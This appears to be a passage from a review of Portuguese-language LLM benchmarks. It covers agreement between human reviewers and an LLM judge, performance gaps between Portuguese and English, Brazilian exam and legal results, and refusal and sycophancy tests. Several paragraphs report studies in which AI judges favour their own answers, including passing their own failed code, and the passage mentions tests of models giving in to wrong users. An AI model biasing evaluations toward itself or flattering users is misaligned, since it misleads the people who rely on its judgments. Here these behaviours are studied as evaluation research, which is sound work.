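|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 and reviewer 2 | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| Reviewer 1 and Sabiá-4 | 89.5% | 0.69 |
| Reviewer 2 and Sabiá-4 | 87.0% | 0.64 |

Raw agreement flatters a marker when most answers are good. If a reviewer accepts 80% of the criteria, a program that accepts everything without reading will agree with that reviewer 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two markers achieve:

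κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The figures for reviewer 1 and Sabiá-4 imply a chance agreement of about 66%. Two markers who each accepted 78% of criteria at random would agree that often, because both would accept 0.78 × 0.78 = 61% of the criteria and both reject 0.22 × 0.22 = 5%. Kappa is then (89.5 − 66) / (100 − 66) = 0.69. For the two reviewers, the implied chance agreement is about 69%, and kappa is (94.5 − 69) / (100 − 69) = 0.82. A program that accepted everything would have a kappa of zero.

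By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. The two reviewers disagreed with each other on 11 of the 200 criteria, while Sabiá-4 disagreed with one reviewer on 21 and with the other on 26. It mostly erred by being lenient, accepting criteria that the reviewers rejected. If it is equally lenient with every model, all the scores are a little too high but the ranking is unaffected.

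### Could Sabiá-4 have favoured itself?

Kappa pools the verdicts on all five models, so a marker can agree well with people overall and still be more generous to one model. Santos and colleagues report finding no evidence of systematic leniency towards any model family, but the paper does not name the five models or say whether Sabiá-4 was one of them. If it was not, the check provides no direct evidence of how Sabiá-4 marks its own answers.

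If it was, its share of the sample would be 11 answers and 40 criteria. If Sabiá-4 wrongly accepted 10% of criteria for other models and 15% for itself, the difference would raise its score by about half a point out of 10, as much as the gap between its 8.60 and first place. In the sample, that would be two extra mistakes in 40 criteria. The margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points either way, so the check would almost certainly not detect it.

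*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers, suggests how large a sample such a check needs. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors and then judged one another's answers without being told who had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The team had calculated beforehand that it would need about 119 pairs of scores to detect a fairly small bias of 0.3 standard deviations. By the same calculation, a check with 11 answers could reliably detect only a bias of about one standard deviation or more.

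A model may still favour its own answers when the marking criteria come from official answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied marking by yes-or-no criteria, the method that BLUEX v2 uses. Some of their criteria were tests of computer code, where running the program shows whether an answer passes. Even there, most models wrongly passed their own failed answers more often than those of unrelated models. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about four points out of 100 more than a panel of models did, after allowing for its general strictness. Llama models showed no such preference there, so the bias varies from model to model. The study did not include Sabiá-4. If Sabiá-4 had given itself a bonus like GPT-5's, removing that bonus would move it from eighth to fifteenth in the subject breakdown.

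A model that writes the marking criteria determines which parts of an expected answer count, and it may include points that its own answers would tend to contain. The human reviewers' agreement with Sabiá-4 doesn't show whether this happened, because they used the same criteria.

The best evidence for the authors' position comes from another Maritaca AI benchmark, *Prosa*. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had 16 models respond to 1,000 real conversations with Brazilian users, and used GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4 as separate markers. When the markers gave each response a single overall grade, they disagreed about the ranking, and only Gemini 3 Flash put another Gemini model first. When they checked yes-or-no criteria instead, all three ranked the 16 models in the same order, with Sabiá-4 ninth even by its own marking.

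That makes gross favouritism unlikely, but the two set-ups differ. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria for Prosa, and the team then discarded about a third of them, including those that every model met or every model failed. Scores were also more spread out in Prosa, where the average gap between neighbouring models was 3.3 points out of 100. Sabiá-4 was 3.7 points behind the model above it, so it would not have gained a place even if it had scored its own answers two or three points too high. On BLUEX v2, one point separates Sabiá-4 from twelfth place.

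The subject scores fit either view. By its own marking, Sabiá-4 ranks only fourteenth of 21 in mathematics, where a criterion often depends on a number and leaves little room for lenient marking. It ranks fifth in Portuguese and in history, where a marker has to judge prose. We would expect this pattern from a model trained to write well in Portuguese, but also from a marker that gives higher marks to its own style.

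Santos and colleagues have published the expected answers, the criteria and all 18,480 responses, so anyone can have a model from another company write new criteria and mark the responses again. This would be cheap, since the original marking cost about 83 dollars.

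## What testing in Portuguese adds

Researchers who build tests in Portuguese justify them with three claims: models do worse in Portuguese than in English, translated tests miss local knowledge, and models rank differently in different languages. Enough scores are now public to check each claim.

### The gap between Portuguese and English

A fair comparison of two languages requires translation, because the questions must be the same in both. *PoETa v2* (Almeida, Pires and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison, using part of a 44-task benchmark with 12 native tasks and 32 translated from English. The native tasks include entrance exams and questions about proverbs. The translated tasks cover skills such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning.

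Guessing earns more on some tasks than on others, so the team converted every result to a normalised score:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

A model that answers 62.5% of four-option questions correctly scores (62.5 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.5, or 50 on a scale where 100 is a perfect score. A model that answers 50% of open questions correctly also scores 50, because guessing earns nothing there. Pure guessing scores 0 on both tasks, but its raw percentages would average 12.5%.

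Some of the translated tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large collection of English tests. The team ran these in both languages on 27 models, including the following (7B means 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts):

| Model | Portuguese | English | English lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 14.0 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| Sabiá 7B | 26.3 | 28.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.3 | 29.7 | 0.4 |
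| Curió 7B | 30.9 | 27.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 52.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 63.5 | 62.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 64.7 | 74.2 | 9.5 |
| Sabiá-3 | 62.8 | 59.4 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 72.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 2.0 |

Of the 27 models, 23 did better in English, by an average of about 3.5 points across all the models. Llama 1 7B scored half as high in Portuguese as in English, because Meta had filtered most languages other than English out of its training data. Maritaca AI made Sabiá 7B by training that model on another 10 billion tokens of Portuguese, about 1% of the amount in its original training. Sabiá 7B scored 12.3 points higher than Llama 1 7B in Portuguese and 1.0 point higher in English. Llama 1 apparently had many of the skills the tasks require but could not use them in Portuguese.

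Later general models closed most of the gap without special training. Llama 2 7B scored almost equally well in both languages, and Llama 3.1 8B's scores were 2.6 points apart. The gap also shrank with size, averaging about 5 points for models with fewer than 5 billion parameters and about 3 points for the larger open models.

Qwen 3 14B, a recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores much lower in Portuguese than in English. The team suggests two possible reasons, the mix of languages in its training data and contamination. If contamination raised its English score, the gap would not reflect a weakness in Portuguese. Translation errors could also widen the gap, since a badly translated question is harder only in the Portuguese version. The average disadvantage may therefore be smaller than 3.5 points. It may also have changed since 2025, the year of the newest models in the comparison.

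### Knowledge of Brazil

Translated questions seldom require knowledge of Brazil, but BLUEX has a tag for those that do. Almeida and colleagues tested Meta's first LLaMA models and the Sabiá models made from them on the questions without images. The scores, in percent, were as follows (the last column follows from the published figures):

| Model | Brazilian knowledge (89 questions) | Mathematical reasoning (188) | All except mathematical (450) |
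|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 24.7 | 25.5 | 25.6 |
| Sabiá 7B | 55.1 | 25.0 | 55.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 | 27.1 | 65.6 |
| Sabiá 65B | 77.5 | 23.9 | 79.6 |

Sabiá 65B answered 69 of the 89 Brazilian questions correctly, compared with 58 for LLaMA 65B, but got six fewer mathematical questions right. Its gain on the Brazilian questions was 12.3 points, slightly less than its gain of 14.0 points on the non-mathematical questions as a whole. For the 7B models, both gains were about 30 points. The extra training helped with almost everything except mathematics, which could equally reflect better reading of Portuguese or more knowledge of Brazil.

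Curió 7B provides better evidence. Some of the same researchers made it by training Llama 2 7B, which already had almost no language gap, on about 100 billion more tokens of Portuguese. On PoETa v2, its normalised score rose by 10.9 points on the tasks about Brazil and by 5.3 points overall, while its scores in code and mathematics fell slightly. Added local knowledge would produce this pattern. The much smaller Curió 1.1B had similar training but lost 1.8 points on the Brazilian tasks, so a model may need to be a certain size to benefit.

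The clearest advantage for a Brazilian model is in law. Maritaca AI trained Sabiá-4 on data that included Brazilian legal texts, and Laitz and colleagues then tested it on federal legislation. The model either reads an excerpt and picks the law it comes from, or reads the name of a law and picks the matching excerpt, with five options in both cases. Sabiá-4 scored 97.4%, compared with 88.6% for the best setting of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 77.8% for the previous Sabiá.

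Maritaca AI designed this test itself and had not yet published it when the results came out in February 2026. It also chose a skill, recognising the text of laws, that training on legal texts directly improves. The same model was less impressive elsewhere:

| Test | Sabiá-4 | Best Gemini 3 Pro setting |
|---|---|---|
| Federal laws (%) | 97.4 | 88.6 |
| 13 multiple-choice exams (%) | 86.6 | 95.0 |
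| Written bar exam (out of 10) | 7.49 | 9.05 |
| Written exams for judges (out of 10) | 5.08 | 7.79 |

The 13 exams include ENEM and the licensing exams for lawyers and accountants. All of them took place after Sabiá-4's training data ended, but Laitz and colleagues do not confirm this for the rival models. Gemini was clearly ahead in the written legal exams, where candidates have to apply the law as well as recognise it. Training on local texts gave Sabiá-4 an advantage in recall that did not carry over to legal reasoning and drafting.

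Exams and laws also leave out what people in Brazil pick up outside school. *BRoverbs* (Almeida, Bonás and Santos, 2025) tests some of that knowledge with 193 Brazilian proverbs. GPT-4 wrote three short stories to illustrate each proverb, and the researchers checked and corrected them. A model has to choose which of five stories fits a proverb, or which of five proverbs fits a story. For example, "What comes easy, goes easy" matches a story about a man who wins money gambling, spends it on parties and ends up in debt.

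Guessing on the Portuguese proverb test would score 20%. Llama 1 7B scored 22%, Llama 2 7B 23% and Sabiá 7B 28%. Llama 2 had done equally well on BIG-Bench in English and Portuguese, although Portuguese made up only 0.09% of its training data, so the translated tasks gave no sign that it would fail on proverbs. But the researchers did not run a matching test with English proverbs, so Llama 2 might be bad at this kind of task in any language.

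All six commercial models scored between 95% and 97%. Two were Maritaca AI's. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and two of Anthropic's Claude models, came from companies with no particular focus on Brazil. Large general models evidently learn these proverbs without special training. Some of the proverbs also exist in English, such as "Don't judge a book by its cover", so a model can learn them without learning much about Brazil.

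### Whether rankings change

The best evidence from outside Maritaca AI concerns text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. In *MTEB-BR*, Stekel (2026) tested 93 of them on 22 native tasks in Brazilian Portuguese, such as finding the right tax rule or court decision. Fifty-five of the models also appeared on a global multilingual leaderboard.

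The correlation between the global and Portuguese rankings was 0.75 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.89), where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. One model, Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, ranked 3rd of the 55 on the global leaderboard but 49th in Portuguese. It would probably have been a poor choice for a Brazilian search engine, despite its global rank.

Besides differing in language, the two leaderboards contain different tasks, and Stekel deliberately left out translated ones, which accounts for part of the disagreement. There was good reason to leave them out, because contamination can survive translation. On one translated search test, models scored higher the more they had trained on the English original.

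PoETa v2 isolates the effect of language better, because its BIG-Bench tasks are the same in both versions. The 27 models' published scores rank them in nearly the same order in Portuguese and English, with a correlation of 0.97. A correlation that high is easier to get when models range from very weak to strong, as these do. The order near the top did change. Qwen 3 14B was first in English and third in Portuguese, while Sabiá-3 rose from seventh to fifth. Still, changing the language alone seems to affect rankings much less than changing the subject matter.

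### Current models on Brazilian exams

General models do well on Brazilian subjects. Godoy ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on the 4,515 text-only questions in Alvorada-Bench. The two best, OpenAI's o3 Pro and o3, which newer models have since replaced, scored 94.6% and 94.5%. Across all 20 models, accuracy averaged 93.9% in the human sciences and 62.7% in mathematics. A lack of local knowledge is probably not the main problem, because it should have made the human sciences one of the weaker subjects.

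The questions go back to 1981 and have long been public, so Godoy treats the scores as upper limits. But memorisation would presumably have helped in mathematics too, so it does not easily explain the difference between subjects. A better objection is that much of the human sciences section covers subjects that are not specific to Brazil, such as philosophy and world history.

The exams also varied in difficulty. The models averaged 86.2% on ENEM, 86.1% on UNICAMP's exam and 82.1% on USP's, but 68.1% on ITA's and 61.4% on IME's, the entrance exams of two engineering institutes. The choice of prompt, which had greatly affected GPT-4's scores in 2023, changed each model's score by at most 1.6 points.

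Entrance exams still separate weak models from strong ones. The lowest score in Godoy's test was 60.5%. The Open Portuguese LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, uses ENEM, BLUEX and the bar exam as three of its nine tests (Silva, Gomes and Branco, *CLARIN-PT-LDB*, 2026).

The differences among the leading models are now too small for a single exam to measure. At an accuracy of 95% on 180 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, and the best models of 2026 score above 95% on the multiple-choice BLUEX. Professional exams leave more room to tell models apart. *Sabiá-2* (Almeida, Abonizio and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.9% on ENEM 2023 but averaged 74.6% across 38 exams, most of them for students finishing a degree.

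A new edition of ENEM solves the problem of memorised answers, but the exam can still be too easy for language models. In InfoMoney's *Enem 2026* (2026), teachers said the latest mathematics and natural sciences tests required a lot of text interpretation, which language models are good at.

### What the exams leave out

Models with similar exam scores can differ greatly in everyday usefulness. Laitz and colleagues also tested models on practical tasks in Portuguese, such as paying a bill through Pix (Brazil's instant payment system), buying football tickets and searching the web. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 84.0% and 83.0% on the 13 exams, but 40.5 and 77.3 out of 100 on the practical tasks.

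The exams also cover only Brazilian Portuguese. Silva and colleagues, at the University of Lisbon, built a leaderboard for European Portuguese that includes 327 questions about Portugal. The questions do not name the country, so a model has to infer from the European spelling and wording that "What is the longest bridge?" refers to a bridge in Portugal. Meta's Llama 8B answered 9.8% correctly, and Gervásio 8B, a version with extra training on European Portuguese, answered 11.3%, a difference of only five questions. The best model, Gervásio 70B, answered 30.8% correctly.

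Entrance exams don't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests or gives in to a user who is wrong. Maritaca AI's BRACEval, which the Sabiá-2 paper introduced, tests both on a small scale. It has 150 conversations in 13 categories, most of them about ordinary skills such as writing, coding and extracting information. Ten conversations contain harmful requests, such as a request for help getting a fake medical certificate. Another ten contain questions that a model should decline to answer because they are unclear or beyond its abilities.

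Another twenty test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In half of these, the user asks a factual question, such as which Brazilian state has the most Indigenous people, and then doubts the answer whether or not it is right. A good model checks its answer and keeps it if it is right. In the other half, the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the right one from the start.

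GPT-4 compared the answers of two models at a time and chose the better one. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and inconsistent verdicts counted as a tie. Sabiá-2 Medium beat each of three rivals, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, on all ten harmful requests, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the rivals complied with them. The later Sabiá-4 report gives only an overall win rate against GPT-4o, 53.8% for Sabiá-4, which combines safety with writing, mathematics and the other categories.

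Silva and colleagues measured refusals directly and on a larger scale. They translated 939 requests that a model should not fulfil from English into European Portuguese and corrected the translations by hand. Llama 70B responded safely to 91.8% of them, and Gervásio 70B, the version with extra Portuguese training, to 86.0%. With this many requests, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 8B versions of the two models both scored 83.6%, so extra training in Portuguese does not always weaken refusals. The judge was also a Llama 70B model and may have favoured answers in its own style.
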